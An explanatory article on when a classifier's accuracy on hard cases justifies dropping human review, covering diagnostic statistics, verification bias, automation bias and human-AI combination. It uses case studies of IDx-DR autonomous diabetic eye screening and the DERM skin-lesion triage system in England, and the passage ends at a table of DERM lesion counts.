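# When a classifier's performance on hard cases justifies removing human review from high-stakes decisions

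## What it means to compare a classifier with a human reviewer

A classifier is software that sorts a case into one of a few categories, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off. Suppose a family doctor sends a photograph of a patient's mole to a skin clinic, and the clinic's classifier scores it as very unlikely to show cancer. The clinic can discharge the patient based on that score, or it can have a dermatologist look at the photograph first. The second option is human review, in which a person with the power to change the outcome examines the case before the decision takes effect. Without human review, the patient hears sooner and the dermatologist has time for someone else. But if the mole is a melanoma that the classifier missed, nobody at the clinic will notice until the patient comes back.

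Screening programmes must decide whether to keep human review of mammograms, and border agencies face the same choice with passport photographs. Before a clinic removes the review, it needs to know how the classifier's errors compare with the human reviewer's, and which patients they affect.

### Scores, cut-offs and right answers

Two figures describe how well a given cut-off works. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. If a low score means "probably harmless", lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more healthy patients, so each cut-off, or operating point, has its own pair of figures. Human readers have unwritten operating points too. One dermatologist sends nearly every odd-looking mole for biopsy, while another sends only the more suspicious ones. A classifier with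 higher sensitivity than a dermatologist may therefore simply have a lower cut-off. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because if 6% of referred moles are cancers, a program that cleared every patient would be right 94% of the time.

Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off (the ROC, or "receiver operating characteristic", curve) and report the area under the curve. That area includes cut-offs no clinic would use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance on software that helps clinicians read scans, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends also reporting sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off where a clinician would act.

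Comparing a classifier with a human reviewer requires scoring both against a reference standard, which is the best available answer, such as a biopsy, an expert panel's judgment, or a year or two of follow-up. Where no such standard exists, the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends the term "percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. A study that scores a classifier against one radiologist's opinion measures only agreement, so it cannot show that the classifier is better than that radiologist.

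Even a good reference standard may not be applied to every case. Clinics biopsy the moles that somebody found suspicious, so a cancer that both the dermatologist and the classifier cleared gets no biopsy and never counts as a miss. Statisticians call this verification bias. One remedy in the FDA's 2007 guidance is to apply the reference standard to every case where the two methods disagree and to a random sample of cases where they agree, then adjust the estimates.

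### With and without a reviewer

Autonomous use means that the classifier's answer takes effect with no human review of that case. Selective automation limits autonomous use to cases the classifier scores as clear-cut and sends the rest to people. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a common form with two cut-offs. Software decides cases that score below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and people decide those in between. In their simulations, widening this middle band eventually adds very little benefit. A medical clinic might automate only the low end, so that software clears the plainly harmless cases and a doctor sees everyone else.

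The word "autonomous" has a looser meaning in American medical billing. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) describes three levels of autonomy used by the American Medical Association. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis, and a physician must act before anything happens. At level II, it starts the next step but alerts a physician, who can override it. At level III, it goes ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to intervene. Level III is autonomous use as defined above, level I is human review, and level II could be either, depending on whether anyone actually checks the alert.

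Staff can still supervise a classifier after they stop reviewing each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person can correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which staff watch the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or restrict it. Systemic oversight protects later patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose melanoma the classifier has just labelled benign.

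### Kinds of study

A reader study is a controlled experiment in which people, and often a classifier, judge the same set of cases with known answers. In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. If readers see the cases twice, with and without the software, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sittings so that memory does not help them. Disease is uncommon in ordinary practice, so organisers usually add extra diseased cases, and they add extra difficult ones for what the agency calls a stress test. Either change can affect how people read the cases. A radiologist who sees a cancer every few scans will probably read differently from one who sees a cancer every few days. The agency also advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them, because that would bias the result.

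An accuracy audit checks either decisions already made in real use or a deployed system's performance on independent test data. Audits of real use avoid the artificial setting, but their reference standard is usually less complete, for the reason just given about biopsies.

In a paired design, the human and the classifier judge the same cases, so neither can score better by getting easier ones. A randomised design assigns patients by chance to one procedure or the other and follows what happens to them. It costs far more, but each patient gets only one course of care, so researchers need separate groups to find out whether people under one procedure end up sicker. The FDA acknowledges that a trial in real clinics may be impractical for very rare diseases because it would have to enrol too many patients.

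Many trials aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of two percentage points on sensitivity, the classifier passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference (classifier minus human) lies above minus two. The result holds only for the measure the trial used, so a trial that measures overall sensitivity does not show non-inferiority for any particular kind of cancer. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that accuracy studies of AI should report, which at least lets readers check what a study measured.

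### Four meanings of "hard case"

A hard case belongs to a type of case that the human reviewer, the classifier or both get wrong much more often than average. People use the phrase for at least four different situations, and evidence about one may be no use for another.

Some cases are hard because they are rare. A few melanomas, for example, have no pigment and look like a harmless pink spot. A classifier's training data may include only a handful of them, while a specialist who has read about the type and seen two may recognise a third. Test sets will contain just as few, so poor performance on these cases can go unnoticed.

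Some cases are ambiguous even to experts, which can make the reference standard unreliable too. The FDA acknowledges that there may be no consensus on the reference standard, or that it may be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients. If three pathologists split two to one over a biopsy, a study cannot firmly establish whether the classifier or the dermatologist was right about the photograph of the same lesion. A second opinion on that photograph may add little, but new information helps, such as another photograph in three months.

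A classifier may handle cases unlike its training data badly, such as those from a new make of scanner or a different population, while still giving a confident score. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trained a classifier to predict when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, then applied it to ten river stations. A check on how far the new data lay from the training data flagged every case, so the system sent everything to review. This was safe but automated nothing, and the check did not show which predictions were wrong. Such checks can also miss problems. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), they catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images, which can degrade a classifier's performance without being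 flagged.

Finally, someone may have altered the case to get a wrong decision. How often a weakness appeared in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will appear, because a person who finds an alteration that works will use it again. A weakness that appeared in one of a thousand test images can appear in every image a fraudster submits. Gaube and colleagues count spotting malicious manipulation among the tasks of human oversight, but whether people are good at it needs to be tested separately.

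### How an average hides hard cases

Take 1,000 cancers, of which 970 are ordinary and 30 are of a hard type.

| Type of cancer | Number | Classifier finds | Human finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 970 | 98% (about 951) | 95% (about 922) |
| Hard | 30 | 40% (12) | 80% (24) |
| All | 1,000 | 96.3% (about 963) | 94.6% (about 946) |

The classifier detects more cancers overall and, given enough cases, would pass a non-inferiority test on overall sensitivity. But it misses 18 of the 30 hard cancers, while the human reviewer misses 6. It catches about 29 more ordinary cancers than the human and 12 fewer hard ones, so the human is the better choice if missing a hard cancer does more than about 2.4 times the harm of missing an ordinary one.

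The average also depends on how common the hard type is. Once it makes up more than about 7% of cancers, the human performs better overall as well, so a hospital that sees more of these patients could be worse off relying on a result that was valid elsewhere.

The table assumes that somebody has sorted the cancers into ordinary and hard, but often nobody has. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem. The label "cancer" covers several visibly different things, and a classifier can do well on the label overall while failing on one of them. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets. As remedies, the paper tested finer labels, manual error review, and algorithms that group similar images without labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) added that the failures often do not correspond to the information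 hospitals record. Breaking results down by age and sex is easy, but it will not find a problem caused by one clinic's camera.

### Why rare cases need large studies

Suppose the clinic has identified its hard type of cancer and wants evidence that the classifier finds at least 95% of such cancers. If the classifier misses none of the cases the clinic collects, how many cases does the clinic need?

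If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples above 30 and warns that "zero events" does not mean zero risk, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to subgroups too. The 1,000 cancers above included 30 of the hard type. If the classifier had found all 30, the upper bound on its miss rate for that type would still have been nearly 10%.

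Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 hard cancers without a miss. If the hard type makes up 3% of cancers and 6% of referrals have cancer, about one referral in 550 is a hard cancer, so collecting 59 takes about 33,000 referrals. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 hard cancers, or roughly 52,000 referrals. Even a classifier that truly finds 98% of the hard type has only about a 30% chance of getting through 59 without a miss.

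These figures are for the classifier alone. Showing that it does as well as a human on the hard type generally takes more data, because the human's rate is uncertain too. The EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy* explains one item of the standard reporting checklist for diagnostic studies. It states that no such study determines a test's true sensitivity, and that with imprecise estimates "overoptimism lurks".

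An easier way is to gather hard cases from the archives of many hospitals, as in the FDA's stress test. This could realistically yield 59 cases and a usable estimate of how well the classifier handles the type. It would not show how often the type appears at a given clinic, or how alert a dermatologist would be when it appeared on a busy afternoon.

### When review is worth keeping

Human review is worth keeping when the harm it prevents by correcting errors exceeds its cost plus the harm it causes by introducing errors. People tend to forget that reviewers introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct answer for no good reason, or refers an unresolved case for a further decision. A hospital that logs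 only how often doctors overrule the software cannot tell how many of those changes corrected errors and how many introduced them.

Suppose that, for some kind of case, the classifier's answer is wrong with probability r, the answer after review is wrong with probability h, an error does harm L, and a review costs c. Review is worthwhile when (r − h) × L is greater than c. For a possible melanoma, c is tiny compared with L, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether review lowers the error rate at all.

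The two kinds of error seldom do equal harm, and this affects which predictions are worth reviewing. In Yu and colleagues' main river scenario, missing a dangerously warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer never errs, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%. The costs were illustrative, but the same kind of imbalance exists in a clinic, where a wrong "harmless" result can kill and a wrong "suspicious" result usually means an unnecessary appointment.

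Human reviewers make mistakes too, so Yu and colleagues show that, if the only aim is more correct answers, sending a set of cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on that set, regardless of their accuracy over all cases. In the example of the 1,000 cancers, a human who replaced the classifier's answer with their own in every case would find 12 more hard cancers but 29 fewer ordinary ones. If the same human reviewed only the hard type, the clinic would gain the 12 without losing any ordinary ones. It would then find 97.5% of all cancers, more than the human or the classifier would find alone.

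This case for selective automation depends on the classifier's score sending the hard cases to the human. A classifier that is confidently wrong about pink melanomas will clear them along with the harmless spots. Better estimates of the classifier's error risk do not always fix this. On the river data, a learned estimate ranked likely errors slightly better than the classifier's plain confidence did, but it led to higher costs (0.567 units a day against 0.416), partly because it sent more days to review.

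### Comparing whole procedures

Most published comparisons test the classifier alone against a human alone. But in a clinic deciding whether to drop review, the reviewer usually sees the classifier's answer, so results for unaided dermatologists do not describe that clinic's current procedure. The three procedures to compare are therefore the classifier alone, a human alone, and a human who sees the classifier's answer.

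A classifier that outperforms a human reviewer can still gain from review. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, the classifier alone misses 37. If every patient flagged by either the classifier or the human is referred, and their errors are independent, the two together miss about 5. This also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, the pair flags 19%. Requiring both flags reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill after one flag and an 83.1% chance after two independent flags.

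The dermatologist and the classifier probably don't make errors independently. They look at the same photograph, and a reviewer who has seen the classifier's answer may go along with it, which is called automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

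*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while people who saw the AI's answer reached 69%, less than the AI alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

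Their update for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and shows the same pattern. Humans and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Results were better where the human and the AI divided the work. This is some encouragement for selective automation, but the comparison is between different experiments and does not establish cause.

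A clinic should not necessarily drop review as soon as the classifier outperforms the dermatologist, because the dermatologist assisted by the classifier may still do better than the classifier alone. In Amin and colleagues' model, a human who perfectly combined the AI's information with their own would always add something. But the human they model treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation even when it rests on evidence the human has already seen, and so counts that evidence twice. The harm grows with the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With the values they use for illustration, at 45% overlap the AI's information must be about 1.55 times as precise as the human's before the AI alone does better than the assisted human. At 67% overlap the figure is about 1.1, and above 75% the AI's information need only be more precise than the human's.

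The model measures average error and leaves out the cost of review, and the pooled experiments also mostly measure average performance. Neither can rule out that a dermatologist lowers average performance by second-guessing the classifier on ordinary moles, yet still catches most of the pink melanomas. To test this, a study has to score the assisted human separately on the hard cases and include enough of them to give a reliable answer.

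## Diabetic eye screening: the first authorised diagnosis with no doctor reading the image

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. An assistant at a family doctor's practice takes the photographs, the software returns a result within seconds, and no clinician has to look at the pictures. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker, then called IDx, is now Digital Diagnostics.

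### The disease and the photograph

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina over years. At first they bulge and leak a little, and the patient notices nothing. In proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye. Fluid can also swell the macula, the central patch of retina that people read with. This swelling is called macular oedema. Treatment works best before sight deteriorates, so doctors recommend regular examinations even for people who see well.

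IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula. It gives one of three results: "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or image quality insufficient. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist for an examination, while one with a negative result comes back in a year. In practice, only the negative result takes effect without a doctor, so the dangerous error is a negative result for someone who needs treatment.

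### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States. None had a diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with persistent blurred vision or floaters. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye before, took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scanned the macula with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures its thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades retinal images for large clinical trials, judged the severity of disease by majority vote without seeing the software's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside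 contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

The investigators had discussed two pass marks with the FDA beforehand, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software scored 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. It gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose images the reading centre could grade.

The sensitivity figure comes from 198 people with more than mild disease, of whom the software found 173. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The formal statistical test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

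To find more participants with the disease, the organisers began partway through the trial to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. This enrichment supplied 101 of the 198 participants with the disease and 218 of the 621 without it. Because it changed the mix of people without the disease, the analysis adjusted specificity to what it would have been without enrichment, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. Sensitivity was not adjusted. If enrichment brought in more advanced disease, which is easier to see, sensitivity in routine screening may be a little below 87.2%.

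### A pass mark instead of a doctor

The trial compared IDx-DR with a fixed performance target, not with doctors examining the same patients, so it cannot show whether patients are safer with the software or with the doctor they would otherwise have seen. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists using an ophthalmoscope found 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease. But those studies involved different patients, and another alternative to the software is to have trained graders read photographs sent from a clinic. The English screening programme expects its graders to find more than 85% of the disease that needs referral. Although IDx-DR looks excellent compared with the ophthalmoscope results, it looks ordinary by the English standard. A non-inferiority trial against such graders would have been more informative, though it would have needed many more than 198 diseased patients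 to use a narrow margin.

The best defence of the fixed pass mark is that many of these patients were not having their eyes examined, so there was no doctor to compare the software with. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If 100 people have disease that needs referral and only half of them attend an examination that never misses it, the examination finds 50 cases. If all 100 are photographed at their family doctor's practice instead, software with the sensitivity measured in the trial finds 87.

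*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes the ACCESS trial of people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Everyone in the group offered autonomous screening completed an eye examination, against 22% of those given a referral and education. But the trial compared a camera in the clinic with an appointment elsewhere, and a person could have read the images from the same camera.

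A trial in Tanzania comes closer to isolating the software's effect. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and a Tanzanian hospital followed 2,378 people in an existing screening programme. For the standard group, clinicians graded the images later and phoned with the result, while the AI group got an automated grade and counselling on the spot. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 35.9% of those with referable disease in the AI group reached a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard group. Getting an immediate result, with someone there to explain it, probably accounts for much of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the AI group still did not reach a specialist in that time.

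This argument is much weaker where a working programme already examines most patients, as in England. It is also weaker if a negative result from the software leads people to skip a full eye examination they would otherwise have had. These trials measured attendance, and Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* that evaluations of autonomous screening have mainly measured accuracy and efficiency rather than whether patients keep their sight.

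### What the graders count as disease

IDx-DR's measured sensitivity also depends on how referable disease is defined. In a study of the Hoorn Diabetes Care System in the Netherlands, summarised by Ansari and colleagues, three retinal specialists graded photographs that IDx-DR had also assessed. The software found 91% of referable disease by the criteria of EURODIAB, a European diabetes study, but only 68% by the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. If the pass mark were 85%, the software would pass under the EURODIAB criteria but fall 17 percentage points short under the international scale.

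Specificity was nearly the same on both scales (84% and 86%). Negative results were correct 100% of the time on the first scale and 97% on the second, but this measure, like overall accuracy, looks good whenever disease is uncommon.

The graders' equipment matters too. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts worked from the same photographs as the software. In the pivotal trial, the readers had wider photographs that also showed depth, so they could see disease that did not appear in the software's images. OCT scans revealed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients, and the Wisconsin readers had identified only 6 of these from the photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps partly because of other damage in the same eyes.

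### When the photograph is unreadable

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tried IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. An ophthalmologist examined every patient with dilated pupils, which served as the reference standard. The staff took the photographs without dilating drops, however, and for a third of the patients the software gave no result, because the pictures were poor, incomplete or missing. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

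| Ophthalmologist's finding | Patients | Software flags | Software clears | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 313 | 165 | 18 | 130 |
| Mild or none | 1,403 | 164 | 798 | 441 |

Sensitivity is 165 out of 183 (90.2%) if patients without a result are excluded, slightly better than in the pivotal trial, and 165 out of 313 (52.7%) if they count as failures. A clinic that also refers every patient without a result would refer 295 of the 313 diseased patients (94%), but it would refer 900 patients altogether, 571 of them only because the software gave no result. A referral helps only the patients who go, and the case for IDx-DR starts from the fact that many don't.

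Leaving these patients out also distorts the sample. At Karlsburg the software had no result for 42% of the patients with more than mild disease, compared with 31% of the rest. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, looked for the reasons in an overlapping group of 875 patients from the same hospital. The main reasons included cataracts, small pupils and age. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, and those with unreadable pictures were 61. The operator's practice also mattered. On a medical student's first day, 47% of the picture sets were unusable. None were on the fourth day, but after a break of more than six months 19% were.

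Karlsburg's procedure was stricter than the pivotal American trial's because Hunfeld and colleagues did not let staff retake pictures that the software had rejected. In the American trial, staff could retake them and, after three failed attempts, dilate the pupils, which nearly a quarter of participants needed. The software accepted the first attempt for only 64.7% of participants, much the same as at Karlsburg. The 96.1% of participants it could eventually assess is therefore a figure for clinics willing to use eye drops and spend time on retakes. Even with these steps, the software could not assess 33 patients, 10 of whom had more than mild disease. Counting those 10 as missed lowers the trial's sensitivity to about 83%.

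The camera may matter too. Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* that the FDA requires a specific camera model for such software, while Europe allows any.

Having a doctor read the same photographs would not have solved the problem. When an ophthalmologist graded the Karlsburg photographs, sensitivity was 78.2% on the readable ones and 48.2% over all patients. The ophthalmologist raised far fewer false alarms than IDx-DR, with a specificity of 99.4% against 83.0% on readable photographs. But a second opinion on a bad photograph could not replace the eye drops or examination the patient needed.

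### Eight systems on the same English images

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) is the largest independent comparison. The researchers invited 25 companies to submit software, and eight accepted. The maker of IDx-DR was invited but did not take part. The researchers ran the eight systems on images from about 200,000 consecutive screening visits in north-east London, where staff routinely dilate patients' pupils. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade, from up to three graders. All figures below are percentages, and the sensitivities exclude patients whose images the human graders found unreadable.

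| System | Referable disease found | Flagged without referable disease | Found, White patients | Found, Black patients | Found, South Asian patients | Proliferative disease found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 69.5 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 39.8 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8 | 60.1 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 25.5 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 95.8 |
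| DRISTi | 87.2 | 44.0 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 98.7 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 19.1 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 97.1 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 13.5 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 96.8 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 24.6 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 97.7 |

The English programme requires its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Of the eight systems, only Remidio does so, and none meets both of IDx-DR's pass marks. These results don't show that the systems are worse than IDx-DR, because nobody ran IDx-DR on these images and a "positive" here could mean any sign of retinopathy or an image the software could not assess. Rudnicka and colleagues propose a different use, in which the software clears low-risk patients and people grade the rest. A false alarm would then take up a grader's time but need not send anyone to hospital. They estimate that this would remove between 26% and 77% of the human grading, depending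 on the system.

For the more severe grades of disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between population groups. It varied more for referable disease as a whole, mostly because of mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula, which makes up three-quarters of referable cases. DRISTi detected a smaller share of the disease in Black patients than in White patients but also raised fewer false alarms among them (38% against 54%), so the same cut-off was in effect stricter for Black patients.

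First-line human graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as needing referral, while the eight software systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5%. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude from figures like these that all eight did as well as or better than the graders on the more severe disease. The comparison slightly favours the software, because its figures count a flag for any retinopathy, while the graders' figure counts only referrals. When any retinopathy counts for both, the graders caught 98.4% of proliferative cases, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did better. Verification bias favours the graders, however, because senior graders recheck only a tenth of the patients whom a first-line grader has cleared.

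Smaller studies of the same products report much better results. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, tested an Italian version of Retmarker on 1,051 patients, and it missed no referable disease. But only 25 cases were referable, none of them severe, and the ophthalmologist did not grade macular disease separately, although Retmarker did worst on macular disease in London. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* reports 100% sensitivity for MONA and compares its performance with the thresholds IDx-DR had to meet, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. In London, MONA's sensitivity was 84.2%, just below that threshold.

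### Severe disease, and diseases nobody asked about

IDx-DR flagged all 16 patients with proliferative disease in its pivotal trial. By the calculation behind the rule of three, this result is still compatible with missing about one in six such patients. The Karlsburg study included 134 severe cases. The software cleared 2 of them and gave no result for 56, so unreadable images were a much bigger problem for these patients than wrong results.

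Hunfeld and colleagues also examined 26 patients whose disease severity IDx-DR had underestimated. In 23 of them (88.5%), an ophthalmologist looking at the photographs had underestimated it too, possibly because the damage lay outside the frame. Human review of the photographs would therefore have corrected about three of the 26 errors.

Other systems have missed cases of disease. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms, not named in the published results, on images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and one algorithm caught only 74% of proliferative disease.

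Some systems also give confident answers when they should give none. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted patients with unreadable images as needing referral, MONA's sensitivity among those aged 75 and over fell from 76% to 59%, because MONA had cleared many of these patients. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in EVisionAI, a Chinese system that detected 97% of vision-threatening disease overall but almost always misclassified it when the gel inside the eye was severely clouded.

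IDx-DR looks only for diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema, so a negative result does not rule out other eye diseases such as glaucoma. In the pivotal trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of the disease. Another 13 unflagged patients had changes that can indicate age-related macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that there is no widespread evidence that screening for these diseases is effective, as there is for diabetic retinopathy. Patients who would otherwise have had no examination are no worse off, but those who skip a full examination because of a negative result may lose the chance of an early diagnosis.

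### Who is liable

IDx-DR's maker accepts contractual liability for the software's diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, because most companies selling medical AI disclaim liability and leave it with the doctor, who may have had little control over the decision. Leaving liability with the doctor would be especially awkward for a system like IDx-DR, because the family doctor isn't trained to read retinas and the eye specialist never sees patients with negative results.

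The maker's promise gives an injured patient someone to claim against, at least when the software misses retinopathy in a readable photograph. It is less clear who would be liable for missed glaucoma, which the software was never designed to detect, or for harm to a patient whose photograph was unreadable and who never went to the follow-up appointment.

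## Skin lesions in England: automatic discharge, with review kept where cases are few

Many of the patients IDx-DR screens would otherwise have had no eye examination. In England's urgent skin cancer service, a family doctor has already seen the lesion, suspected cancer and asked for a specialist's opinion. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, can discharge these patients before a dermatologist has reviewed the case. Its performance relative to a dermatologist's therefore matters much more than the equivalent comparison does for IDx-DR.

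The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In its 2024 draft guidance on DERM, NICE asked for more research. In its final guidance, in May 2025, it allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect evidence. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM has gone live at 18 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals), where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist.

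### From photograph to discharge

A nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying attachment called a dermoscopic lens. According to NICE, DERM then labels the lesion as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of two pre-cancers, an atypical mole or benign. Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers, and basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the more severe label.

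If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice to watch the lesion and return to the family doctor if it changes. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist looks at the photographs and decides what to do. This arrangement is called selective automation. Hospitals that also want a human to review the discharges add a "second read", in which a dermatologist, often one paid by Skin Analytics, checks the lesions DERM would discharge and can send any of them to the hospital's own dermatologists.

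Choosing the more severe label reduces missed cancers but increases false alarms. In the consultation responses to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), one hospital doctor said that DERM kept labelling ulcerated basal cell carcinomas as melanomas. The doctor added that it was hard to tell a patient that no treatment was needed after the software had reported a high risk, so biopsies had probably gone up. A doctor at another trust reported a 10% fall in biopsies.

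### Lesions DERM may not judge

DERM may not be used on lesions on the palms or soles (acral lesions), on mucous membranes, under nails or beneath hair. It also may not be used where there are tattoos or scars, or on lesions too big for the lens. In the services already using DERM, about a quarter of lesions went unassessed, some of them because of a network fault or a poor picture. A dermatologist usually looks at these patients' photographs instead.

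A rule based on body site protects patients even where DERM would have given a wrong result with high confidence, because a lesion on the sole goes to a dermatologist regardless of DERM's output. But the rule depends on the person taking the photo to apply it correctly. The doctor who complained about false alarms also warned that a healthcare assistant may not recognise an ulcerated lesion as unsuitable for DERM.

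Exclusions also limit how much work DERM can save. If it assesses three-quarters of referred lesions and discharges half of those, it discharges about 37% of all referred lesions.

### How many lesions the accuracy figures rest on

NICE's final guidance gives DERM a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. The company collected these data from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. Committee slides from NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) show that the data covered 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people, but most of those lesions could not be used to calculate sensitivity.

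| Lesions | Number |
|---|---|
| In all services using DERM | 85,955 |
| In hospital services | 71,552 |
| Assessed by DERM | 53,042 |
| Assessed by a recent version | 38,788 |
| With a final diagnosis as well | 27,747 |
| Cancers among these | 3,708 |
| Melanomas among these | 664 |

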